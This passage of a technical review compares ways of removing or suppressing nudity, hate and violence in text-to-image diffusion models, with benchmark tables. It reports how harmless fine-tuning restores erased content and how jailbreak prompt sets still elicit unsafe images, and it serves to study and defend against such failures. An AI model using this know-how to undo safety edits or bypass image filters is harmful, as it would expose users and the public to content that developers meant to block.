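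The language model that rewrites the prompts also strongly influences what counts as unsafe. One prompt in the supplement asks for an oil painting of a screaming woman in the style of Rembrandt. The safe version asks for a woman "with an expressive face". Wu and colleagues count the removal of the scream as a success, though a painter might well consider it a failure.

### Rewards and denoising paths instead of pairs

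In all these methods, developers prepare the images before training starts. As the model changes during training, its outputs may become quite different from those images. Reinforcement learning avoids this by having the model generate new images throughout training and scoring them automatically.

*FlowErase-RL* (2026) applies this to FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast image generator. It uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a technique developed for language models. For each unsafe prompt, the model draws a group of images and the program gives each one a reward r_i. It then compares every reward with the group's mean r̄ and standard deviation σ_r:

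$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Training makes images with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely. For example, if four images have rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.32, so the best image has an A_i of about 1.3 and the worst about −1.3. GRPO keeps the changes gradual by limiting the size of each update and penalizing distance from the reference model.

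For nudity, the reward has three parts:

$$r = \alpha\, p_{\text{neutral}} + \beta\, p_{\text{sensitive}} + \gamma\, \mathrm{CLIP}(x, c_s)$$

The two p terms are a nudity detector's scores for "neutral" and "sensitive", with α normally positive and β negative. The last term measures how well the picture x matches c_s, a version of the prompt with the nudity removed. Without this term, the model could get a high reward for drawing anything the detector scores as neutral, such as an empty room.

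A separate reward protects unrelated content. It uses harmless prompts with reference pictures and is higher for images that match the prompt and stay close to the reference. Training switches at random between this reward and the erasure reward, with odds that depend on the average erasure reward. When that average is high, training uses harmless prompts more often, and when it drops, training shifts back towards erasure.

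FlowErase-RL left the least nudity of the four methods in its main comparison on this model. Its CLIPScore on harmless captions rose from the original model's 31.33 to 32.57. This is weaker evidence of better pictures than it seems, because CLIP supplies part of both rewards, so training optimizes for something very close to this score. Similarly, a model trained against a nudity detector may learn to produce nudity that the detector misses.

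Kusumba, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *EraseFlow*, avoid detectors altogether. They build on generative flow networks, which learn to produce each result with a probability proportional to its reward. For a diffusion model, this holds if every path from noise (z_T) to a finished picture (z_0) satisfies

$$Z \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(z_{t-1} \mid z_t, c) = R(z_0) \prod_{t=1}^{T} q(z_t \mid z_{t-1})$$

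The product on the left is the probability that the model takes this path when it denoises with prompt c. The product on the right is the probability of the same path in reverse, when noise is added to the picture. R is the picture's reward and Z is a learned constant. Training reduces the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides.

To erase nudity, EraseFlow first generates a complete path with a safe prompt such as "fully-dressed person". It then puts "nudity" into the equation as the prompt c, gives the path a fixed reward and trains the model to satisfy the equation. The model learns to follow paths that lead to clothed people when it is prompted for nudity.

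Kusumba and colleagues prove that the new model treats the unsafe prompt exactly as the original treated the safe one at every step, provided that the loss reaches zero and the original model already satisfies the equation for the safe prompt. Real training guarantees neither condition, so the result describes the method's goal and not what a trained model will do.

The fixed reward worked about as well as a reward from a classifier. With the fixed reward, 2.8% of I2P prompts still produced nudity, compared with 2.1% with the classifier. On jailbreak prompts from MMA-Diffusion, the fixed reward did better, with 0.6% compared with 1.7%. Applying the equation to each step separately rather than to whole paths did much worse, with 8.3% of I2P prompts producing nudity, and eventually became unstable.

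Kusumba and colleagues criticize DUO and similar methods for relying on reward models, which can make training unstable. The criticism applies to FlowErase-RL but not to DUO, because DPO derives its scores from the model and its frozen copy. The more important difference is what developers must supply. Preference training needs matched images, and FlowErase-RL needs pairs of prompts and a reliable detector. EraseFlow needs only a safe prompt to stand in for the unsafe one, so its developers never have to create or store an unsafe picture. OPSD-Erase is similar in this respect, but it trains on the paths the edited model takes from the unsafe prompt, while EraseFlow trains on paths generated from the safe one.

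## Whether the content is removed or only avoided

Researchers may call nudity "erased" from an image generator in three situations, which this section calls removal, avoidance and steering. In removal, the model can no longer draw nudity, whatever the prompt. In avoidance, the model can still draw nudity but doesn't when a prompt asks for it in ordinary words. In steering, the model is unchanged, and a separate step in the program guides each picture away from nudity.

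Testing with prompts can't show whether a model has lost the ability to draw something or only avoids drawing it. If an edited model draws no nudity when given the I2P benchmark's prompts, it may have lost the ability, or those prompts may not bring it out. The difference matters when someone trains the model further, because an ability still in the weights can come back.

### Steering relies on the model's ability

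Guidance during sampling steers the model away from unsafe content without removing what the model has learned about it. SLD subtracts the difference that the unsafe text makes to the denoiser's prediction. If the model had never learned what the text describes, there would be almost no difference to subtract, and a negative prompt would act like an empty one. Both SLD and negative prompts therefore need a model that can still represent the content they steer away from.

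This has one advantage. The program computes the unsafe direction from whatever weights it loads, so later training has no safety edit to undo.

### The argument that erasure is permanent

Gandikota and colleagues claim that ESD removes concepts "permanently", and that users can't get around it even if they have the weights. (Elsewhere in the same paper, they say only that users can't do so easily.) Their argument runs as follows:

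1. Users can leave out filters and guidance, but not a change to the weights.
2. The edited weights no longer contain the concept.
3. Developers can therefore distribute the weights safely.

ESD's training objective does not ensure that the concept is removed from the weights. ESD trains the model to give a different prediction for a prompt such as "nudity", which the model could do either by losing the ability to draw nudity or by responding differently to the word.

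The paper's results show that erasure can be partial. Gandikota and colleagues made ten models, each with one kind of object erased, and used an image classifier to check whether the object still appeared. On average, the classifier recognized the object in 78.2% of images before erasure and 12.6% after. For churches, the rate fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%, because the edit sometimes removed the crosses and left the buildings. For French horns, it fell from 99.6% to 0.4%, but the model could be avoiding French horns while still being able to draw them.

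The conclusion also depends on people using the weights unchanged. Many users fine-tune a downloaded model (train it a little further) so that it can draw their dog or imitate a style. The main ESD experiments tested the edited models without any further training.

### Does training on images go deeper?

*Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* argues that text-based erasure only keeps a model from linking the unsafe prompt to the visual concept, which stays in the network. If developers erase "nudity", the words "naked" and "erotic" may still produce unsafe pictures, and they can't anticipate every such word. The paper's method, DUO, therefore learns from pictures and leaves the cross-attention layers unchanged to make the result less dependent on the prompt.

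This criticism applies well to UCE, which only redirects text vectors, but less well to ESD-u, which does not change the cross-attention layers. However, ESD-u's training target still comes from the word "nudity".

DUO's resistance to jailbreak prompts suggests that its protection covers many wordings. That is still not the same as removal, and its loss gives a reason for doubt. DUO and AlignGuard both measure their progress against a reference model that can draw the unsafe content. For given scores r_s and r_u, the solution behind this loss gives the unsafe and safe images the relative probability

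$$\frac{p(x_u)}{p(x_s)} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x_u)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_s)}\; e^{-(r_s - r_u)/\beta}$$

The exponential never reaches zero for a finite difference in scores, so the trained model can still produce the unsafe image. Suppose the original model is equally likely to draw the safe or the unsafe image, and their scores differ by five times β. The trained model then draws the unsafe image about once for every 148 times it draws the safe one.

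In preference training, the safe image wins every comparison, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between the safe and unsafe images widens. The loss therefore sets no minimum probability for the unsafe image. In practice, the updates weaken as the gap grows, and training eventually stops. Developers also have good reason to keep the tie to the reference model. When DUO's developers reduced β, which controls the strength of that tie, towards zero, the pictures deteriorated and unrelated content changed.

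The formula also describes only which pictures a model produces, so it can't show whether the ability to make unsafe ones is still in the weights. Further training on harmless pictures is a better test.

### What returns after harmless fine-tuning

In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned the model for 5,000 steps on one of three sets of cartoon pictures. The sets were Pokémon pictures, which contained no people, Naruto pictures, which did, and pictures from Danbooru, an anime image site. The researchers excluded explicit images from the Danbooru set and checked the rest by hand, but some had a slight sexual tone.

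They tested ESD and a similar method, SDD, which trains the model to treat the unsafe prompt like an empty one. The table shows the share of images with exposed body parts, averaged over four sets of prompts. Two sets contain explicit requests for nudity, and the other two (I2P and the "country body" prompts) are less direct.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After Pokémon | After Naruto | After Danbooru |
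|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 56.5% | 47.0% | 53.0% | 52.5% |
| ESD, full network | 11.5% | 17.8% | 24.3% | 40.0% |
| ESD, LoRA | 4.5% | 12.0% | 14.0% | 25.3% |
| SDD, full network | 4.3% | 14.8% | 21.8% | 37.8% |
| SDD, LoRA | 3.7% | 21.3% | 27.5% | 38.5% |

Nudity increased in every edited model, most of all after training on Danbooru, the set closest to the erased content. The Pokémon results are the most informative. Those pictures couldn't have taught a model to draw naked people, and training on them made the unprotected model produce less nudity, so the edited models must have kept the ability.

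Harmless prompts also produced more unsafe images. With the full-network version of ESD, the share of images from such prompts that showed exposed body parts rose from 1% to between 3% and 11%.

The nudity returned early in training, before the pictures took on the cartoon style. To find out why, Kim and colleagues subtracted fine-tuning's weight changes from the original, unprotected model. The resulting model generated less nudity, even when prompted for it. The weight changes had apparently included the reverse of the safety edit, though the evidence is a few example images.

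If so, fine-tuning should do less harm when the safety edit is added afterwards. The researchers trained a style LoRA on the original model and then added the safety LoRA. For ESD, the average was 6.1%, compared with 17.1% when the safety LoRA was in place during training. For SDD, it was 1.8%, compared with 29.1%. The drawback is that whoever does the fine-tuning needs the unprotected model.

An unedited model, too, may be able to draw something it rarely draws. When Kim and colleagues asked FLUX.1-dev for signed portraits, 3% had signatures. After 2,000 training steps on unsigned Pokémon pictures, the share rose to 25%.

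### Which edits last

Some methods withstand fine-tuning much better than others. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned the models on randomly chosen material from the same domain. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they trained on pictures of other celebrities. The share of images in which a detector recognized the erased celebrities rose from 14% to 95% with ESD, from 4% to 39% with MACE, and only from 0.1% to 0.4% with UCE.

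They also erased self-harm, hate, violence and harassment, and tested the models on I2P prompts that were especially likely to produce inappropriate images. After fine-tuning, the share of images that Q16 flagged rose from 55% to 84% for ESD and from 28% to 32% for MACE. UCE again changed little, from 65% to 67%, but it had suppressed little to begin with, so fine-tuning could not undo much.

Erased content can appear when nobody requests it. After Suriyakumar and colleagues erased cars and other objects from the model and then fine-tuned it, a prompt for an airplane sometimes produced a car. ESD, UCE, MACE and SDD all had this problem in at least one test.

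Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used much less data in *Erased but Recoverable*. They tested seven methods for erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then fine-tuned each resulting model for 200 steps on four photographs of a dog. They did this in three common ways: DreamBooth, which teaches a model a new subject from a few photographs; LoRA; and Custom Diffusion, which changes only selected weights. The table shows how often test prompts still produced nudity.

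| Erasure method | Before | DreamBooth | LoRA | Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 44% | 50% | 57% | 34% |
| UCE | 28% | 54% | 53% | 58% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 52% | 83% | 70% | 81% |
| SPM | 44% | 58% | 52% | 60% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% | 30% | 25% | 17% |
| ResAlign | 12% | 14% | 14% | 12% |
| SHACE | 2% | 6% | 4% | 2% |

These figures overstate the amount of nudity, because the detector also counted bare feet, armpits and bellies, and there is no unprotected model for comparison. Still, four dog photographs were enough to roughly double UCE's rate. UCE's stability with celebrities evidently doesn't extend to nudity, perhaps because a celebrity's likeness depends on a name in the prompt, while nudity often doesn't depend on any particular word.

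Co-Erasing is an indirect test of DUO's premise because it learns from images as well as text. It suppressed nudity almost completely at first, but much of it returned, so using images was not enough to make the erasure last. ResAlign, whose training simulates later fine-tuning, held up far better.

Li and colleagues' method, SHACE, also uses images, but it restricts where the edit goes. Attention layers contain several units called heads, which work in parallel. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on unrelated subjects and identified the heads whose outputs changed least. They edit all but the 30 most stable heads, reasoning that fine-tuning tends to return stable heads to their original behaviour, which would undo any edit stored there.

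The results support protecting some heads, but not necessarily the most stable ones. When the researchers erased guns without protecting any heads, the rate rose from 0% to 34% after DreamBooth. Protecting the 30 most stable heads limited it to 6%, but protecting 30 random heads or the 30 least stable ones limited it to 4%. Protecting the most stable heads worked better only in tests with jailbreak prompts.

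### Can content return after complete removal?

Suriyakumar and colleagues studied this question in a simplified denoiser that multiplies the noisy image by a matrix W. They assume perfect erasure, so W is zero in all the directions C that represent the erased concept. Fine-tuning then pushes the weights in a set of directions S. The part of this push that falls in the erased directions is at least

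$$\lVert P_C \nabla L \rVert \ge 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

Here ∇L is the gradient of the training loss, P_C keeps only its part in C, 1 − α_t is the proportion of noise at step t, and γ is the smallest overlap between a direction in S and the erased directions. With α_t = 0.5 and an overlap of 0.01, the push is at least 2 × 0.71 × 0.1 = 0.14. The weights tend to change more when the fine-tuning pictures vary little in the erased directions.

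Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that any overlap makes some return inevitable, but their formula doesn't establish this. γ is the smallest overlap, so it is zero if any direction in S has no overlap with C, and the formula then doesn't guarantee any return. They also acknowledge that real networks are not linear.

In the model, weights can reappear in the erased directions even after a perfect edit, so the return of content does not always prove that the edit was incomplete. When the new pictures were of Pokémon or a dog, however, an incomplete edit is by far the more likely explanation, because those pictures contained nothing from which a model could learn human nudity.

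### The missing comparison

None of these three studies tested a model trained by preference optimization, so they can't show whether DUO or AlignGuard would keep its protection after the same fine-tuning, or whether either would do better than ESD or UCE.

The closest evidence comes from language models, where preference training is a standard safety method. Kim and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning these models on harmless data weakened their safety training. They also cite evidence that safety training mostly changes how strongly existing parts of the network respond and leaves the underlying abilities in place. Image generators may behave differently, but developers have little reason to assume that preference training removes content for good. To test this directly, researchers could fine-tune a DUO model and an ESD model on the same harmless pictures and measure how much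 nudity returned in each.

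## How much unsafe content each method suppresses

Without protection, Stable Diffusion 1.5 produces harmful images for 35%, 36% or 42% of I2P prompts, depending on which research team did the counting. A rate of 13% after treatment therefore means something different in each study. A sounder comparison takes several methods that one team tested on the same model and asks what share of the flagged images each one removed:

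$$\text{relative reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{IP with protection}}{\text{IP without protection}}$$

A fall in IP from 0.36 to 0.18, for example, is a reduction of 50%.

### AlignGuard against guidance and erasure

Liu and colleagues tested all three families on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used SLD at its Medium setting for sampling-time guidance, ESD-u and UCE for concept erasure, and their own AlignGuard for preference training. The prompts came from I2P, the CoProV2 test set (8,000 prompts), and Unsafe Diffusion, which has 932 human-written prompts covering five kinds of harm. The table gives the IP for each set, with the relative reduction in brackets.

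| Method | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion | CoProV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| UCE | 0.30 (17%) | 0.38 (27%) | 0.33 (35%) |
| ESD-u | 0.25 (31%) | 0.21 (60%) | 0.22 (57%) |
| SLD-Medium | 0.19 (47%) | 0.30 (42%) | 0.27 (47%) |
| AlignGuard | 0.11 (69%) | 0.16 (69%) | 0.07 (86%) |

(The paper's text gives AlignGuard's IP on I2P as 0.08, but its tables have 0.11. The 0.08 belongs to the larger SDXL model.)

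AlignGuard suppressed the most unsafe content on every prompt set. SLD came second on I2P, and ESD-u came second on the other two. One possible reason for this difference is that ESD-u learns from the names of concepts, whereas SLD compares predictions for the picture as it forms. CoProV2 prompts name a harmful concept by design, while most I2P prompts are innocuously worded.

AlignGuard also reduced the IP on I2P by 66% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 (from 0.35 to 0.12) and by 74% for SDXL (from 0.31 to 0.08).

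AlignGuard's largest reduction, 86%, was on CoProV2, which also supplied its training data. The training and test prompts differ, but the same language model wrote both, about the same 723 concepts. Liu and colleagues therefore tested AlignGuard on 8,000 other prompts, covering 200 concepts that aren't in CoProV2. The IP fell by 85%, from 0.41 to 0.06. The unfamiliar concepts evidently made little difference, so the weaker results on I2P and Unsafe Diffusion probably have more to do with how people write prompts.

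People's judgements agreed with the detectors. Liu and colleagues asked 23 volunteers whether images from 35 unsafe prompts were free of gore, sexual content and other offensive material, and AlignGuard's images did much better than the other methods' images. But these prompts also came from CoProV2, so AlignGuard had the same advantage.

### Seven names or 723 concepts

AlignGuard was trained on 15,690 pairs of prompts with their images, while the other three methods in this comparison received only the names of the seven categories, such as "hate" and "harassment". It is hard to tell from a word like "harassment" what the pictures look like, so the word gives an erasure method little information about what to remove.

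Liu and colleagues first tried giving every method all 723 concepts. UCE collapsed most severely, but ESD-u also broke down.

| Method | IP on CoProV2 | IP on I2P | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0.51 | 0.36 | 33.52 |
| SLD, 723 concepts | 0.28 | 0.20 | 32.49 |
| ESD-u, 723 concepts | 0.10 | 0.18 | 19.01 |
| UCE, 723 concepts | 0.02 | 0.25 | 3.06 |
| AlignGuard, 723 concepts | 0.07 | 0.11 | 32.32 |

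ESD-u reduced IP by 80% on CoProV2, but its CLIPScore fell by more than 40%, so many images probably passed as safe only because they no longer showed what the prompt described.

UCE may have fared worst because it redirected so many concepts. Stable Diffusion 1.5 represents each piece of a prompt as a vector of 768 numbers, and UCE edits the matrices that multiply these vectors. If the 723 concepts have independent vectors, redirecting them all determines what a matrix does in 723 of its 768 independent directions, leaving only 45 for everything else the model should be able to draw.

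SLD stayed stable because it does not change the model's weights, but it also gained nothing from the longer list. The text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens at a time, so SLD could not have processed 723 concepts as a single text.

The erasure methods needed a list longer than seven names but shorter than 723 concepts. When Gandikota and colleagues erased SLD's 20 unsafe terms, ESD-u cut the IP for both shocking and sexual content by more than half, compared with the 31% reduction that Liu and colleagues measured on I2P as a whole. Erasing about 20 descriptive terms would have provided a stronger baseline for comparison with AlignGuard.

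The choice of what to erase matters even more when the target is too narrow. Liu and colleagues also tested a ready-made ESD-u model with only nudity erased, and its IP on CoProV2 was 0.48, compared with 0.51 without protection. The same kind of model suppresses nudity well, but CoProV2's prompts cover seven kinds of harm.

SLD was at a disadvantage for a different reason. Liu and colleagues compared AlignGuard with a fairly mild form of it. In tests by Schramowski and colleagues, SLD's Max setting reduced the IP on I2P by 77%, more than the 69% that AlignGuard achieved here. The figures come from different studies, so they don't prove that SLD-Max is better.

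### Sexual content and broader harm

A second comparison, by Ruan and colleagues, shows a pattern that an average over seven categories hides. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 on all of I2P, on its sexual prompts alone, and on sexual prompts from NSFW-56K, which are more explicit. They used the Strong setting of SLD and included RECE in the comparison, which repeats UCE's edit to remove what the first edit missed. The table gives the share of images flagged, again with the relative reduction in brackets.

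| Method | I2P, all seven categories | I2P, sexual prompts | NSFW-56K, sexual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 35.5% | 31.9% | 57.1% |
| SLD-Strong | 18.8% (47%) | 11.9% (63%) | 36.4% (36%) |
| ESD-u | 21.3% (40%) | 5.1% (84%) | 14.1% (75%) |
| UCE | 24.2% (32%) | 5.8% (82%) | 14.7% (74%) |
| RECE | 23.5% (34%) | 4.7% (85%) | 13.7% (76%) |
| AlignGuard | 13.2% (63%) | 10.5% (67%) | 19.8% (65%) |
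| T2I-SPO | 17.1% (52%) | 4.4% (86%) | 13.7% (76%) |

On sexual prompts from I2P, the three erasure methods removed 82% to 85% of the flagged images, compared with 67% for AlignGuard. Across all seven categories, the erasure methods removed only 32% to 40%, while AlignGuard removed 63%.

Concept erasure suits nudity because a few words name it and it looks similar across pictures, so an edit aimed at "nudity" covers most of the problem. Harassment and self-harm are harder to erase because no short list of words covers every picture of them, and many such pictures are harmful only because of what is happening in them. AlignGuard does comparatively well on these scenes, possibly because its training pairs contain thousands of examples of them.

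The type of training doesn't explain everything. T2I-SPO also learns from pairs of images in seven categories, yet its results resemble those of the erasure methods more closely, with a reduction of 86% on sexual prompts and 52% overall. Nudity may be easier for any method to remove than other harmful content. T2I-SPO's training can also favor a harmful picture when the safe alternative is poor enough, which may leave more harm in categories where its estimate of harm is less certain.

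SLD-Strong did much worse on the explicit prompts, where 36.4% of its images were still flagged. Its threshold test may be one reason. If a very explicit prompt pushes parts of the latent further in the unsafe direction than SLD's general list of 20 terms does, the test leaves some of those parts uncorrected. The length of the list probably hurts too, since Xiang and colleagues found that SLD suppressed sexual content far better when its text named nothing else.

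Ruan and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion's built-in image filter, the simplest alternative to these methods. It left 10.0% of images flagged on I2P's sexual prompts and 17.5% on the explicit ones, both slightly below AlignGuard's rates.

### What counts as nudity

Ruan and colleagues also used NudeNet to count exposed body parts, and the ranking of the methods depends on which parts are counted. Their totals include feet, bellies and armpits. The table shows those totals beside the counts for breasts, buttocks and genitals only.

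| Method | I2P sexual, all parts | I2P sexual, breasts, buttocks and genitals | NSFW-56K, all parts | NSFW-56K, breasts, buttocks and genitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 485 | 210 | 1,993 | 992 |
| SLD-Strong | 160 | 61 | 1,029 | 358 |
| ESD-u | 62 | 16 | 313 | 47 |
| UCE | 75 | 17 | 345 | 65 |
| RECE | 47 | 7 | 336 | 73 |
| AlignGuard | 137 | 30 | 470 | 37 |
| T2I-SPO | 43 | 4 | 303 | 68 |

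On the explicit prompts, AlignGuard left more exposed body parts than any other method that changes the weights, but the fewest breasts, buttocks and genitals. Armpits made up more than half of its total. An operator would therefore rank AlignGuard above T2I-SPO on these prompts only if they didn't object to bare arms. On I2P's sexual prompts, AlignGuard left more exposed body parts than T2I-SPO and the erasure methods, and also more breasts, buttocks and genitals.

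(The same table in the paper has a row for the built-in filter in which five of the six counts for I2P are identical to those for SLD-Strong. At least one of the two rows probably contains a copying error.)

### Do different teams get the same results?

Xiang and colleagues provide a third comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in their study of CASG. Without protection, 42.2% of images were harmful. The rate fell to 12.7% with SLD, 13.7% with AlignGuard (listed under its earlier name, SafetyDPO), 20.0% with SAFREE, 21.5% with RECE and 26.7% with UCE. Wizwand's *Text-to-Image Safety on I2P*, a web page that collects benchmark results, lists matching rates.

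The next table puts the relative reductions on I2P from the three teams side by side.

| Method | Liu and colleagues | Ruan and colleagues | Wizwand listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 17% | 32% | 37% |
| ESD | 31% | 40% | less than 1% |
| SLD | 47% (Medium) | 47% (Strong) | 70% |
| AlignGuard | 69% | 63% | 68% |

AlignGuard's results are the most consistent. Two teams with rival methods measured almost the same reduction in unsafe content as its developers did, which is better evidence than any single study provides. UCE suppressed less unsafe content than AlignGuard and SLD in all three tests.

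The figures for SLD vary with its setting and support the suspicion that the Medium setting understated how much unsafe content SLD can suppress. In the third test, SLD and AlignGuard performed almost equally. Xiang and colleagues built CASG on top of SLD, so they had good reason to choose strong SLD settings, and they used the Max setting elsewhere in the study.

ESD barely reduced unsafe content in the third test, which doesn't match its results in the other two. This is probably because the version used in the third test targeted only a narrow category, such as nudity, or trained only the cross-attention layers.

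Another method that leaves the weights unchanged also did well against trained models. *SPOT* (2026) projects unsafe prompts onto safer ones before generation. It had the lowest IP in its comparison on CoProV2, I2P and Unsafe Diffusion, and the gains carried over to Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL without retraining those models. CoProV2 is the in-domain set for both SPOT and AlignGuard, so AlignGuard's lead over the older methods may come as much from its data as from preference training.

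### Comparisons within preference training

Liu and colleagues omitted DUO, the earlier method that trains on unsafe-safe pairs, from their main table because they couldn't train it on several categories at once. For their supplement, they used DUO's official code to train one model against violence and another against nudity. The table shows the IP on the matching I2P prompts.

| Model | Violent prompts | Sexual prompts |
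|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| DUO, violence | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| DUO, nudity | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| AlignGuard | 0.06 | 0.11 |

AlignGuard did far better, but DUO's results are strange. The model trained against nudity barely affected the images generated from sexual prompts, while the one trained against violence reduced sexual content much more. By contrast, *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (October 2026) found that DUO cut the number of exposed body parts in images generated from I2P prompts from 744 to 12 on a fast model based on Stable Diffusion.

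The two studies used different models, training pairs and measures, and the measures may explain part of the gap. A picture in which DUO has covered the person could still count towards IP if Q16 classifies it as offensive. Even so, a fall from 0.41 to 0.39 is so small that something probably went wrong in training, and AlignGuard's advantage over a well-trained DUO model is likely to be smaller than it appears in the table.

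SafetyBPO, which trains a second model on the unsafe side, reduced the IP on I2P by 71%, about the same as the 69% that AlignGuard's developers measured for their own method. The supplement to *SafetyBPO* compares the two methods directly only through example pictures. These favour SafetyBPO, but its developers chose them.

### Hateful prompts

Hate is a harder test than nudity because the harm often lies in how a picture portrays a group of people. In *DETONATE*, Kaippilly Mana, Borah and colleagues (2026) built a dataset from hateful posts about race, gender and disability. They used the posts as prompts for several image generators and made ten images for each post. From each set, vision-language models and human annotators picked one image that was visibly hateful and one that wasn't, which produced about 100,000 pairs for preference training.

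The table shows automatic toxicity scores for three methods, and lower is better. The first two are ordinary preference training (the diffusion version of DPO) and SAFREE, which filters unsafe meaning out of the prompt's vectors. The third is an extension of DPO introduced in the same paper as these results.

| Method | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| SAFREE | 0.24 (23%) | 0.22 (21%) |
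| Ordinary DPO | 0.19 (39%) | 0.17 (39%) |
| Best extended version of DPO | 0.12 (61%) | 0.11 (61%) |

Ordinary DPO removed nearly twice as much of the toxicity as SAFREE did. This fits the results on broad harm, since a filter that looks for unsafe words has little to detect when the harm comes from how the image portrays its subject.

The extended version adds a term that compares the prompt's vector e_x with the vectors of the safe image (e_s) and the unsafe one (e_u). In the best version, closeness between two vectors a and b is exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²), where σ sets how quickly it fades with distance. The added term is the logarithm of the ratio of the two closeness values, which simplifies to

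$$\log\frac{\kappa(e_x, e_s)}{\kappa(e_x, e_u)} = \frac{\lVert e_x - e_u\rVert^2 - \lVert e_x - e_s\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The term is positive when the safe image is closer to the prompt than the unsafe one is, so training rewards safe images that still relate to the prompt's subject.

The comparison favours preference training because both versions of DPO were trained on DETONATE's pairs and tested on DETONATE's prompts, while SAFREE had no training. Kaippilly Mana and colleagues describe the test prompts as held out, but they give about 25,000 as the size of both the test set and the whole prompt collection, so it is unclear how many of the test prompts were new to the trained models.

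The results for the extended version call for particular caution. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, its CLIP score rose from 0.347 to 0.465. If the score is the plain cosine between CLIP's vectors, as its size suggests, 0.465 is above the range of roughly 0 to 0.4 that Hessel and colleagues observed. The rise would also mean that the pictures became much less hateful while matching hateful prompts much better.

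### Jailbreak prompts

Three teams measured how often jailbreak prompts still produced unsafe images from a model with preference training. The first two also tested erasure methods.

| Study | Prompt set | Unprotected | UCE | ESD-u | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (AlignGuard) | MMA-Diffusion | 43% | – | 22% | 8% |
| | Ring-A-Bell | 67% | – | 43% | 12% |
| | SneakyPrompt | 57% | – | 21% | 9% |
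| | P4D | 48% | – | 23% | 7% |
| Ruan and colleagues (T2I-SPO) | MMA-Diffusion | – | 36.8% | 33.8% | 30.2% |
| | SneakyPrompt | – | 12.0% | 9.0% | 5.5% |
| *SafetyBPO* | MMA-Diffusion | 57% | – | – | 7.4% |
| | Ring-A-Bell | 49% | – | – | 7.5% |
| | SneakyPrompt | 54% | – | – | 3.6% |
| | P4D | 71% | – | – | 16% |

Preference training suppressed more unsafe content than erasure in each comparison, but the margins differed widely. AlignGuard produced about a third as many unsafe images as ESD-u on MMA-Diffusion, while T2I-SPO beat ESD-u by less than four percentage points on the same kind of prompts. Liu and colleagues based their prompts on CoProV2, which gave AlignGuard some advantage.

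SafetyBPO achieves the rates in the table only with both of its models. With just the positive model and its image-level preferences, 31% to 36% of the jailbreak prompts still produced unsafe images.

None of the three studies above tests guidance, so they don't show how it compares with the other methods. In tests by Jain and colleagues, the guidance method TraSCE stopped nearly all the Ring-A-Bell prompts.

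### How detector errors change the picture

The detectors flag some harmless images, so even a perfectly safe model would score an IP above zero. When Liu and colleagues generated images from harmless COCO captions, the detectors flagged 6% of them. AlignGuard's IP of 0.07 on CoProV2 is therefore almost as low as a model can score. For I2P, Schramowski and colleagues estimate a false alarm rate of about 9%.

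False alarms make every method look weaker than it is, and they affect the best methods most. Suppose the detectors catch every unsafe image and wrongly flag a share f of the safe ones. If the true unsafe share is p, they flag p + (1 − p)f of all images. Solving for p gives

$$p = \frac{\mathrm{IP} - f}{1 - f}$$

The next table applies this to the I2P results from Liu and colleagues.

| Method | Reduction as measured | Reduction if f = 0.06 | Reduction if f = 0.09 |
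|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 17% | 20% | 22% |
| ESD-u | 31% | 37% | 41% |
| SLD-Medium | 47% | 57% | 63% |
| AlignGuard | 69% | 83% | 93% |

The correction doesn't change the order, but the true reductions could be much larger than the published ones. It is only a rough guide, because f depends on the pictures. For example, with f at 0.09, AlignGuard's IP of 0.07 on CoProV2 would give a negative share of unsafe images. The formula also doesn't account for unsafe images that the detectors miss. Small differences between low scores, such as the one between SLD and AlignGuard in the third team's test, are well within this uncertainty.

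SLD-Max reduced the average rate of inappropriate images by 77%, but a few prompts evidently still produce mostly unsafe images. Schramowski and colleagues estimated what would happen if someone generated ten images for each of 25 I2P prompts and looked at the worst prompt. About 96% of that prompt's images would be inappropriate without protection, compared with about 60% under SLD-Max.

Nearly every team also tests its own method against other people's. The team knows how to tune its own method, and it chooses the prompts, the settings for the other methods and sometimes the metric, as Ruan and colleagues did for T2I-SPO.

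### Newer and faster models

Most of these comparisons use Stable Diffusion 1.5, which dates from 2022. Many current generators need only a few denoising steps, and methods designed for about 50 steps may behave differently on them. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* tested nudity removal on two such models, both derived from Stable Diffusion and run with four steps and no classifier-free guidance. The table shows how much each method reduced the number of exposed body parts across I2P and five sets of jailbreak prompts.

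| Method | Family | DreamShaper-V8-LCM | SD-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFREE | Prompt filtering | 3% | 50% |
| UCE | Erasure | 70% | 39% |
| ESD-x | Erasure | 70% | 22% |
| ESD-u | Erasure | 79% | 96% |
| FADE | Erasure | 98% | 83% |
| DUO | Preference training | 90% | 89% |
| AlignGuard | Preference training | 93% | 98% |
| CePU | Preference training | 96% | 99% |

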